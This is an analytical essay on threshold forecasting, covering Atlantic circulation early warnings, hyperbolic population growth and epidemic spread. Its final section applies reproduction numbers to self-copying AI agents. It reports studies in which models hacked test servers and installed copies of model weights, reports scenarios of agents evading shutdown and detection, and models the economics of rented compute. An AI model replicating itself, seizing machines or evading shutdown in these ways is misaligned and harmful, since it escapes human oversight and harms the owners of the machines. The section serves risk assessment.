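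Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used monthly sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 for an area of the North Atlantic whose temperature is thought to follow the strength of the circulation. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Both variance and autocorrelation rose above their earlier range in 50-year windows centred on about 1970 or later.

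Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen then estimated a date for the collapse, much as Fermi had forecast the critical layer. In a simple fold, the square of the inverse variance falls in a straight line if conditions drift steadily towards the tipping point. They fitted a line starting in 1924 and extended it to zero, which gave 2057. The last points on the line are from the 1990s, so this forecast extends it by about sixty years. A second method, which fitted the whole model to the data at once, gave 2065, with a 95 percent interval from 2037 to 2109. The estimate moved to 2123 when they corrected for global warming by subtracting the global average once instead of twice.

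Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, replied that the method presupposes a collapse. When they simulated 10,000 series from a system that cannot tip, the second method gave a collapse date every time. They also found that variance in the temperature records rises as coverage improves, even if the ocean hasn't changed, because the procedure that fills gaps in the sparse early measurements smooths out some of the variation. When they applied the method to other temperature datasets and other indicators of the current, the estimated dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700, and in some cases it predicted no collapse.

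The reply is convincing about the date, but it doesn't show that the current is safe. Niklas Boers, who co-wrote it, had previously reported signs of instability in the AMOC. Ben-Yami and colleagues consider the evidence of slower recovery much less sensitive to these problems, and still statistically significant after accounting for them. Slower recovery means that the current has become less stable, but it is an additional assumption that its stability will keep declining to zero.

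Since then, researchers have looked for other kinds of evidence. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* (October 2025) supplements the temperature records with shells, a natural archive. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) applied the usual statistics to a simulated collapse and found that the results depended on the period analysed. Partly for this reason, other researchers look for physical precursors instead. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) reports a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream moved 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward drift since 1993, but not a jump.

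In 2026 it was still unclear whether the Atlantic overturning circulation was approaching collapse. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, published that June, reports that the latest full assessment by the UN's climate panel found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the main climate models, though the panel was less confident in this finding than in earlier assessments. The paper also mentions newly identified mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, calls the present evidence from early-warning signals highly uncertain, because variability has risen in some places and fallen in others nearby. He also doubts that anyone can yet distinguish an approaching collapse from a gradual, reversible change.

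### False alarms and missed warnings

Researchers often test early-warning statistics on collapses that have already happened. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this can make the statistics look more reliable than they are. They simulated a population that was not approaching a tipping point, because its conditions stayed constant. It still collapsed by chance in 266 runs, and in many of these the variance and autocorrelation had risen beforehand. A population that dies out by chance must first move far from its usual level through a quick series of unlucky events, and this movement resembles critical slowing down.

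The prosecutor's fallacy is named after trials in which a prosecutor shows that few innocent people would match the evidence and concludes that a person who matches is probably guilty. Similarly, if warning statistics rose before most known collapses, we still don't know how often they rise when no tipping point is near. Dai and colleagues avoided this error by measuring all their replicate populations instead of selecting the ones that had collapsed.

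The 266 collapses are examples of *noise-induced tipping*, in which random shocks push a system over the boundary while its conditions stay the same. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings argue that such collapses give no true early warning. These collapses become much more likely near a tipping point. The formula and estimates that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use for the Atlantic current give an average wait of hundreds of thousands of years when 44 percent of the distance to the threshold remains, and about 50 years when 15 percent remains. By the same estimates, a rise in variance would be a reliable warning only from about 60 to 20 years before the threshold. Earlier, the rise is too small to detect in a 50-year window, and later, the current may tip by chance first.

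One unusually large shock can have the same effect. When Dai and colleagues added salt to some of their yeast for a day, populations at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors died out even though they had not reached the tipping point. Critical slowing down can show that a system has become more vulnerable to a shock, but not when the shock will come.

A system can also tip because conditions change too fast, which is called *rate-induced tipping*. Suppose that a changing climate moves a system's stable state at speed r, and that the system, trailing by a distance d, follows at speed d(1 − d). The system's speed peaks at 0.25 when d = 0.5 and falls to zero at d = 1, the boundary beyond which it tips. At r = 0.24, the system settles 0.4 units behind the stable state. At r = 0.26, it can't keep up and eventually crosses the boundary. The stable state remains just as stable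 throughout, and the system would have returned to it if the change had stopped before it crossed the boundary.

If r rises gradually towards 0.25, recovery slows down, and an observer might get a warning. But if r jumps from 0.1 to 0.3, the system crosses the boundary after about ten recovery times, which is too short a period to estimate variance or autocorrelation reliably. One recovery time is how long a small deviation normally takes to shrink to about a third of its size. Lohmann reports that modellers have produced rate-induced tipping of the AMOC in ocean and climate models, but nobody knows how common it is in the most advanced ones.

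Rapid change can also delay the warning signs at an ordinary tipping point. When Lohmann simulated a simple fold in which conditions changed quickly, variance and autocorrelation rose clearly only long after the system had passed the threshold. He found this rise by comparing 10,000 runs. Estimates from single runs, which are closer to what an observer would have, rose much less.

An observer who measures the wrong quantity may miss that a system is slowing down. In several climate models, the volume of water that the AMOC carries, the obvious thing to measure, shows no warning before a collapse. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) shows mathematically that if two species make each other's numbers oscillate, the autocorrelation of either one need not approach 1. Titus and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*,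 describe systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall rather than rise before the system switches to another state.

### Whether AI development suits the method

Critical slowing down can occur only in a system that returns to a steady state after a disturbance, so it can't help find a capability threshold. A model that becomes slightly better at helping a poisoner doesn't return to its earlier level, so there is no recovery time to measure.

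The AI research loop is also a poor fit, because its inputs keep growing and it has no steady level to return to. Capability tests typically give one score per model, and developers change the data, design and training compute between models, so the scores form a short series from different systems. A break in that trend may be important, but it isn't a sign of slower recovery. Developers can measure a single model thousands of times during training, where abrupt changes also occur, but a model in training is still learning, so it has no steady state either.

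The method is more promising for groups of agents that pass something on. Suppose faulty instructions enter a group from outside at a steady average rate, and each acceptance leads to k more in the next round. Each round then has, on average, k times as many acceptances as the one before, plus the new arrivals. This is the autoregressive model with a = k, so the autocorrelation between rounds estimates the multiplication factor. If each agent has a 4 percent chance of accepting an instruction it receives, the autocorrelation should be 0.4 with 10 contacts per agent, 0.8 with 20 and 0.96 with 24. Fermi observed the same slowing in his pile, which took hours to respond when it was close to critical.

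An operator could collect a long series without planting any instructions, and after 1,000 rounds the standard error at k = 0.8 would be about 0.02. The operator would have to log acceptances, since the total number of messages might hardly change. Faulty instructions must also arrive at a steady rate. If users send more of them by day than by night, the autocorrelation rises even though k hasn't changed.

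Sudden expansion is a more serious problem. If an operator doubles the number of contacts from 20 to 40 overnight, k rises from 0.8 to 1.6, and there would be no warning in earlier records. The operator could instead add a few contacts at a time and collect a new series after each addition, much as Dai and colleagues measured yeast at one dilution factor after another. The group would take longer to settle each time, because recovery slows as k approaches 1.

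## World population and technology: a forecast runaway that ended

Unlike a lake near its tipping point, the human population has not had a steady state for most of history, but has grown faster as it became larger. In 1960, three researchers fitted a curve to two thousand years of this growth and found that the curve reached infinity in November 2026. Growth began to slow within ten years of their forecast. The date has now passed, so we can see how a curve that fitted the past so well produced a wrong forecast.

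### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, treats population and technology as a feedback loop. A larger population has more inventors. Their inventions, such as new crops and tools, let the land feed more people. While most families live near subsistence, population grows until it uses up the extra food, and the larger population has still more inventors. Population size matters because an invention takes the same effort to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

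The simplest version of the model has two equations. Let A be the level of technology and p the population. On a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. If α is two thirds, income per person is A/p^(1/3). Population grows until income is back at subsistence, so p^(1/3) has to rise in proportion to A. Doubling technology therefore supports eight times as many people, and population grows at three times the rate of technology. In the second equation, technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is the inventiveness of the average person. The growth rate of population is then 3g × p, which rises in proportion to population.

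A simple branching process has a constant k, but in Kremer's loop k rises as the population grows, so growth is faster than exponential.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

The rule is dN/dt = N²/C, where N is the population, t is time and C is a constant. The inverse of the population, 1/N, then changes at a rate of −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −1/C. Because this rate is constant, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date T. This gives 1/N = (T − t)/C, so N = C/(T − t). This curve is a hyperbola, and N approaches infinity as t approaches T.

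The growth rate is N/C, or 1/(T − t). A population that follows the rule and grows at 1 percent a year is 100 years from T, and one that grows at 2 percent is 50 years from it. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. Exponential growth has no such date. At a constant 2 percent a year, a population doubles about every 35 years for as long as the growth lasts.

Fermi found the layer at which his pile would become critical by extending a graph of an inverse count to zero. The same method can be applied to world population. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plots the inverse of world population and gets a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000. Extended to zero, the line gives a date T at which the population would be infinite. Unlike criticality in a pile, this is impossible, so T shows only the date by which the growth rule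 must have failed.

### Friday the thirteenth

Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics expert at the University of Illinois, published the forecast with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying as they become crowded, but the three argued that people are different because they cooperate, and that larger numbers make cooperation more productive. They collected 24 estimates of world population and fitted a curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives its constants:

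N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola derived above. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the choice of the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports a stated margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The table compares the formula's values with the population, in billions.

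| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

The 1960 and 1990 figures are from Kremer's data, and the 2023 figure is from Yakovenko's. For thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), population began to fall behind the formula only around 1993.

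The growth rate fell short of the formula before the total population did. It peaked in the 1960s, at 2.3 percent in 1963 according to IBTimes UK, or at 2.1 percent in 1968 according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In that decade population grew by about 2.0 percent a year, while the formula required only 1.6 percent. By the 1980s the formula required 2.4 percent, and population grew by 1.8 percent. Because population was already above the forecast, it took about another decade to fall below it.

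The day passed uneventfully, as UA.News reports in *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*. The article makes the common mistake of calling the forecast exponential. An exponential curve stays finite at every date, so it could not have given a date for doomsday.

### Kremer's test

Von Foerster and his students had fitted a curve without an economic model. Kremer built one and tested it on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. If more people produce more technology, and better technology supports more people, the growth rate in each period should be proportional to the population at the start of that period. If technology improves for reasons unrelated to population, the growth rate should be unrelated to population.

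Across 37 periods, annual growth rates were about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. Population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates when Kremer counted all periods equally, and for 62 percent when he gave long periods more weight. Three other sets of historical estimates also showed growth rising with population.

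Two series that both rise over time will tend to correlate whatever the cause, so Kremer's other test is more interesting. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. Kremer's model predicts that the largest regions, which started with the most people, would advance fastest. In about 1500, the Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and mainland Australia 0.03. Tasmania had a similar density to mainland Australia despite better land, and its people had fewer tools, lacking even the boomerang. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. Kremer calculates that if size had no effect, the chance of the five regions' technology ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120.

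The ranking supports the loop, but less strongly than those odds suggest. A larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same order even if the number of inventors had no effect. The model also fits the actual population densities poorly. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needed a loop about six times as strong as the one in his main regression, and the model still predicted less than a fifth of the Americas' actual density. He acknowledges both discrepancies.

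The smallest islands may also show a minimum population below which the loop runs in reverse. Tasmanians once made bone tools but lost the skill. Kremer notes that if people can forget technology as well as invent it, a small enough population may lose ideas faster than it gains them and decline towards extinction. He considers this unimportant for the world as a whole, though it would set a critical size for an isolated group.

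### How the runaway ended

In Kremer's simple model, population responds at once to better technology. In reality, there is a limit to how fast people can raise children. As technological progress sped up, population could no longer keep pace, and income per person began to rise.

Higher incomes at first meant more surviving children, but beyond a certain level they meant fewer births. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including longer education and the rising value of parents' time, especially women's. IBTimes UK adds contraception and the move to cities. New ideas continued to raise output, but the extra output no longer increased the population.

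Population growth slowed, but not because food or space ran out. Von Foerster and his students expected technology to keep people fed, and they were largely right. They also recommended halving the birth rate, which is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

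Women now have, on average, about one daughter each who lives to have children of her own, so the multiplication factor of the human population is near 1. Yakovenko quotes a 2024 newspaper report that world fertility may already have dropped below the level that keeps the population constant. The population will probably still rise for decades because so many people are young. IBTimes UK cites a United Nations projection of a peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

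Technology has kept improving since the link broke, but its growth no longer accelerates. Kremer's fuller model, which allows for diminishing returns, helps explain why. With the values he derives from ancient and modern growth, a doubling of technology makes each further percentage gain about 1.5 times as hard. When a doubling also brought eight times as many people, total research effort rose about twelvefold, and growth sped up. If the population stays the same, the same doubling slows technological growth by about a third. A steadily growing population can support steady technological growth, but not explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same kind of theory to explain both why world output accelerated for 10,000 years and why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150.

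### The dispute over the record

Researchers still disagree about whether history followed a hyperbola. The dates at which fitted hyperbolas reach infinity are themselves a reason for doubt. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) calculates that a hyperbola fitted to world output up to 1973 would have reached infinity on 23 July 2005. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated 2052, plus or minus ten years, and Yakovenko estimated 2030.

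The most careful model is Roodman's. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019, and allowed for random shocks such as plagues. In his equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, B. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date, by much the same algebra as before. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 and put the median date for infinite output at 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. The range allows for random events and for error in the estimated constants, but not for the model having the wrong structure, as it would if output growth broke from its past pattern the way population growth did.

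Roodman also tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given year and checking how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, while the four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. The model underestimated how abruptly growth rose during the Industrial Revolution and overestimated recent growth.

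Hanson (2000) instead describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, or growth modes, with a jump to a much faster rate between them. The best-known jumps came with farming and with industry. In this model, growth doesn't rise smoothly to infinity, but it isn't necessarily stable either. Hanson extrapolated from past jumps to suggest that output in the next mode might double in days or weeks, though so few jumps give only limited support for that estimate.

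In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel questions both the data and the curve fitting behind the claim that growth was hyperbolic until the twentieth century, with the growth rate roughly proportional to output. In his view, Kremer's regressions show only that growth sped up at some point, which nobody disputes. Radiocarbon evidence suggests that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, and the data may be too poor to show whether growth was already speeding up before industrialization. If the hyperbolic account is wrong, Garfinkel thinks it most likely that growth within each era was irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling.

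In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, Roodman replies that strict proportionality does not matter, since any B above zero leads to infinity. He also defends Kremer for testing whether the errors in his model looked random, a test that a wrong model would often fail. But he accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and describes the data as so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

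Garfinkel has the better case on the shape of the curve. The competing fits are not independent, because Kremer took most of his early population figures from one reference work by McEvedy and Jones, and Hanson's output series relies on the same estimates. Hanson explains that the economist Brad DeLong filled a gap in the output record using a relation between income and population growth, so part of that series is derived from population data. McEvedy and Jones wrote, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The overall acceleration is much harder to doubt. On Kremer's figures, growth rose from less than 0.001 percent a year before farming to 2 percent in the 1960s, a change far too large to be a counting error.

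### Measuring the links

A curve that fits well can fail when one part of the feedback loop changes, and the change can speed growth up as well as slow it down. Yakovenko fits one curve to the population before 1700 and another to the population from 1700 to 2000. The earlier curve reaches infinity in 3130 and the later one in 2030, so by his figures a forecaster in 1700 with excellent data and the right formula would have been wrong by 1,100 years. He attributes the switch between curves to industry and fossil fuels.

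Statistical tests on the whole curve can also be slow to detect a break. Kremer had data up to 1990, more than twenty years after the growth rate peaked, but when he weighted the periods by length, a standard test still found little evidence of a break in 1970. He still believed there was one, because he knew that rising incomes, not war or disease, had caused the recent slowdown. An observer in 1960 could have looked directly at the link between income and population growth. Families in the richest countries had been getting smaller since the nineteenth century, apart from the baby boom. This would have shown that growth need not continue to the predicted date, though not the year in which the growth rate would peak.

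The smooth curve Roodman fitted implies output of about $79 trillion in 2019, close to the actual $74 trillion. It also implies growth of about 6.4 percent a year by then, but output had doubled since 2000, an average of only about 3.7 percent a year. As with population in the 1980s, the level still looked roughly right when the implied growth rate was already too high.

Yakovenko's forecast of a population peak, like the hyperbola it modifies, depends on the shape of a curve rather than a measurement of how many children people are having. He adds a term that turns the hyperbola into a peak, and forecasts a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030. Popular Science already gives the population as about 8.3 billion in October 2026, but this doesn't refute him, because sources count people slightly differently and his source runs a little low.

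### Copies instead of children

Higher output stopped leading to more people because richer families had fewer children. The number of AI systems able to do an inventor's whole job would not depend on family size. Their owner could spend income on chips, run more copies and use their inventions to earn more income. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that if more output leads to more people, growth can accelerate even though new ideas become harder to find. Copies could take the place of people in that argument. They would also shorten the delay between higher output and more research, since a child takes about twenty years to become a researcher and a copy could start work within minutes.

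Kremer's values give a rough idea of what restoring the link would do. Suppose a doubling of technology doubles income, and the extra income doubles the number of copies. Research effort would then rise to about 2.3 times its previous level, and further progress would become about 1.5 times as hard. The growth rate would therefore rise by roughly half with each doubling of technology, compared with the eightfold increase in the farming loop. If progress became three times as hard instead, growth would slow. Kremer derived his values from whole economies over very long periods, and they may not apply to AI research, which has its own mathematical models.

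The argument is sound if its conditions hold, but the population record can't show that they do. If copies can do only most of an inventor's work, the remaining human work will limit the pace. The supply of chips and electricity might also grow more slowly than the money available to buy them. The new link would still depend on owners choosing to keep spending their income on more copies, and on governments choosing to let them. All of these can be measured before any explosion in output, by tracking how much research the copies can do unaided, how many more copies an extra dollar buys, and how much of the income from their work is spent on running more.

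## Estimating spread: epidemics and self-copying AI agents

Many infections pass from one person to the next within days, so epidemiologists can track several rounds of spread while there is still time to act. They measure this spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one patient infects. R also applies to programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, and would apply to AI agents that obtained computing power and ran more copies of themselves.

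### From case counts to R

Epidemiologists can rarely see who infected whom, so they estimate R from how fast cases grow and how long one infection takes to lead to the next. Suppose cases double every three days and each patient infects others exactly five days after catching the disease. Cases then multiply by 2^(5/3) in each five-day round of infection, so R is about 3.2.

In reality, patients infect others at various times. A simple model assumes that each patient infects b people a day and has a constant chance d of recovering each day. The average patient is then infectious for 1/d days, so R = b/d. Cases grow at a rate of b − d a day, so R = 1 + (growth rate × average infectious period). If cases double every three days, the growth rate is 0.23 a day, and an average infectious period of five days gives an R of about 2.2. The same case counts give 3.2 or 2.2, depending on what we assume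 about timing. Both formulas give exactly 1 when cases hold steady, so we can tell from the counts alone whether R is above or below 1, but not by how much.

Estimating R also requires accurate counts. In early 1992, news media warned that a computer virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on 6 March, and reports of virus incidents rose to unprecedented levels in the two weeks before that date. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) explain in *Computer Viruses* that reports rose because people were checking their machines, not because viruses were spreading faster. People found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Calculating R from these reports would have wrongly indicated an epidemic.

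### Immunity and luck

If a share v of the population is immune and mixes evenly with everyone else, each patient infects only R × (1 − v) people. This falls below 1 once v exceeds 1 − 1/R. At R = 3, two thirds of the population must be immune, so that two of the three people each patient would have infected are protected. The error in R matters because immunity in just over half the population would be enough at an R of 2.2, but at 3.2 it would take more than two thirds.

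Like any supercritical chain, an outbreak with R above 1 can die out by chance, so a few failed outbreaks don't prove that an infection is harmless. In the simple model, the first event is a recovery with probability d/(b + d) or an infection with probability b/(b + d). The probability q that an outbreak from one patient dies out therefore satisfies q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d). Above the threshold, the solution is d/b, or 1/R. The last column of the table gives the number of consecutive failed outbreaks, each from a single case, that would rule out a given R with 95 percent confidence.

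| R | Share that must be immune | Chance that an outbreak dies out | Failures needed to rule out this R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 91% | 32 |
| 1.25 | 20% | 80% | 14 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 8 |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 2 |

In this model, the outbreaks that die out at R = 1.25 have exactly the same distribution of sizes and durations as outbreaks at R = 0.8. Both average five infections, counting the first. The only difference is that one outbreak in five keeps growing at R = 1.25, so studying the ones that die out more closely doesn't help tell the two values apart.

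### Computer viruses and their networks

Researchers at IBM applied this theory to computers around 1990. In their models, an infected machine passes the virus on at a "birth rate" and its owner finds and removes it at a "death rate", so R is the birth rate divided by the death rate. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) concluded that few known viruses turned up in real incidents partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. By 1995, IBM had six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs. Thousands of viruses existed for DOS, the PC operating system of the time, but fewer than a tenth had caused an incident in the sample, and ten caused more than two thirds of the incidents.

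One of the failures shows that R depends on the computers a program can spread to as well as on the program itself. The Brain virus, first seen in 1987, spread when people started their computers from infected diskettes, and it did not infect hard disks. As PCs with hard disks replaced older ones, Brain had fewer chances to spread and nearly disappeared, though its code hadn't changed. White and colleagues conclude that changes in machines and operating systems had more effect than anti-virus software on which viruses were common worldwide.

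They also found that viruses spread more slowly than the simplest theory predicts. If people swap diskettes mostly with the same few colleagues, an infected machine soon has few uninfected machines left to reach, and the number of infections may grow roughly linearly instead of exponentially. A virus can therefore spread slowly because it has few nearby machines left to infect, not because it is weak, and it could speed up on reaching a new network.

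A worm that contacts internet addresses at random is not slowed by running out of nearby machines to infect. In the first minute of its spread in January 2003, Slammer doubled its number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds, which means each infected machine infected another roughly every 12 seconds. The worm reached most of the machines it could infect within about ten minutes. At the early pace, an infected machine would have infected about 300 others in an hour, and stopping the worm would have required 99.7 percent of vulnerable machines to be protected already. When infections follow each other this quickly, nobody can respond during the outbreak, so R has to be estimated beforehand.

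The threshold is lower in networks where a few members have far more contacts than the rest. Suppose that 9,990 computers have 10 contacts each and another ten, the hubs, have 1,000 each, for an average of about 11. If every computer had 11 contacts, a virus would reach R = 1 when it infected each contact with a probability of about 9 percent. In the unequal network, a probability of 1 percent is enough. The virus travels along links, and about 9 percent of all links lead to the hubs, so the computer at the end of a randomly chosen link has about 100 contacts on average. In general, the threshold probability for such a randomly wired network equals the average number of contacts divided by the average of the squared number of contacts.

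In a scale-free network, connections are spread so unequally that the average square of the number of connections per node keeps rising as the network grows, which pushes the threshold towards zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* found no epidemic threshold in its model of such a network, so an infection could persist however weakly it spread. Their companion paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, recovered the usual threshold for networks without extreme hubs. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations*, by Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, later proved that an infinite average square is enough to remove the threshold, whether or not hubs tend to link to other hubs. Real networks are finite, so their thresholds can be very low but not zero.

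According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, a weakly spreading infection persists in a scale-free network but affects only an exponentially small share of it. The paper uses this to explain why computer viruses survive at such low levels, which Kephart and White had explained partly by many viruses being below a threshold. Low infection counts fit both explanations, but the right defence depends on the network's structure. In the example with ten hubs, protecting only those ten machines raises the threshold probability from 1 percent back to about 10 percent. A network's structure can be mapped before a virus spreads through it. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002) did this in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, using the e-mail address books of a large computer installation.

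### R for a self-copying agent

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent setting up a complete working copy of itself, including its weights and the software it needs to run, on other machines without human supervision. In 2024, METR described a scenario it called rogue replication, in which copying is only the first step. The AI systems in this scenario can also acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and can evade shutdown.

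*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a model could in principle reproduce. Copying the file of weights is exact and takes few resources. Training a new model on the old one's output takes billions of words or word fragments and days of computing, and transfers only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that this is infeasible for large models for now, so a rogue agent would most likely copy the file. Exact copying helps defenders because there is no natural selection without variation. The agent therefore can't evolve a higher R as a human virus can, although people could still release a better version.

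Suppose first that each copy rents its computers. A copy earns e dollars a day, costs c dollars a day to run, and survives L days on average. Starting another copy costs s dollars. If each copy spends its whole surplus on new copies, then R = L × (e − c)/s.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the cost of renting a processor. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts that cost at $1 to $2 an hour for a processor that can run a capable small model. At $1.50 an hour, the rent is $36 a day. Suppose a copy earns $40 a day, survives for 30 days and needs $100 to start another. Its surplus is $4 a day, or $120 over its lifetime, so R is 1.2. If the surplus is spent steadily, the growth formula above implies that the number of copies doubles about every 100 days. The chance that a single copy's line eventually dies out is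 five in six.

This R is very sensitive to changes in income and rent, because it depends on the small difference between them. If income falls by a dollar a day, R drops to 0.9. If rent falls to $30 a day, R rises to 3. If cloud companies find and remove copies after 20 days instead of 30, R drops to 0.8. The agent is equally capable in all these cases, so a test of its abilities would give the same score. R would also fall as the copies multiplied, if they competed for the same work.

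If an agent instead seizes computers, it pays no rent, and R is the number of suitable machines a copy finds in its lifetime multiplied by the share it takes over and runs on. Computer virus theory is of limited use in predicting either number. The survey *Computer Virus Propagation Models* found no existing model for programs that spread in several ways at once, such as the Nimda worm, which used four. An agent that can choose a different method each time would be even harder to model.

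### What the tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the longest series of results. The institute, a government body, tests models on simplified versions of tasks that a self-copying agent would need, such as buying computing power or passing the identity checks for a financial account. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously.

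These tests are better at showing that a model can't replicate than that it can. A model that fails a necessary step by every route can't complete the process, but passing every component wouldn't guarantee that it could complete the whole, as the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges. If four steps each succeed 60 percent of the time, independently and without retries, only 13 percent of attempts succeed at all four.

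METR reached a similar judgement in late 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the trend in the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could complete. Even using a figure near the top of the projected range, it thought rogue replication very unlikely within six months. An agent would have to keep working reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it, and METR had found that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tests. METR said a break in the trend could overturn the forecast. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, which is reason for some caution about its independence.

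By May 2026, Air and colleagues had tested the whole sequence from breaking into a computer to running a working copy on it. They built servers that each had one simple security flaw and no extra defences, and gave each agent its target's address. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Broke in with full control | Ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
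| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4 already broke in every time, so the improvement between the two Claude models came from the later steps, where the UK institute had found models weakest. With 36 runs for each model, the difference is far too large to be luck. However, the Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of a Qwen model. The Qwen models copied their own weights, which anyone can download. The newest Claude and GPT models in the experiment date from February and March 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

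The team also let Qwen3.6-27B's copies go on copying themselves. Starting from one instruction, the model copied itself to a second computer, that copy copied itself to a third, and the third to a fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, and showed that a copy can also reproduce. But each copy had exactly one target, so R could not have exceeded 1 in this experiment, however capable the model was.

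At a 33 percent success rate, R stays below 1 unless a copy finds at least three servers like the ones in the test before someone removes it. Later copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded only 6 percent of the time on the third set of targets, which would raise the requirement to about 16 servers. Both figures assume that the model never refuses, but the larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 initial runs. Refusal is weak protection in a model with public weights, because anyone can train the model not to refuse.

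Nobody has measured how many such servers a copy could find. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle, because few machines on the internet have suitable processors and fewer still are both reachable and vulnerable. Real servers usually have defences that the test targets lacked, though these can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

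How long a copy would survive is also disputed. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each copying takes with the ten days that, according to the security firm Mandiant, a typical company needs to detect an intrusion. On those numbers, a copy would have time for more than 200 attempts, and the only limit would be the supply of targets. Hintze expects covert spread to be easy to detect because current models are so large and expensive to run. The ten-day figure comes from ordinary break-ins, and an intruder that takes over an expensive processor and fills a disk gives its owner more to notice. But Air and colleagues point out that large transfers of weights are routine in AI data centres. Neither paper measured how quickly anyone would find a copy.

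Based on a pilot assessment of agents inside four AI companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. This judgement is more worrying than the one from late 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable, because an unauthorised deployment might run on the company's own computers and never spread.

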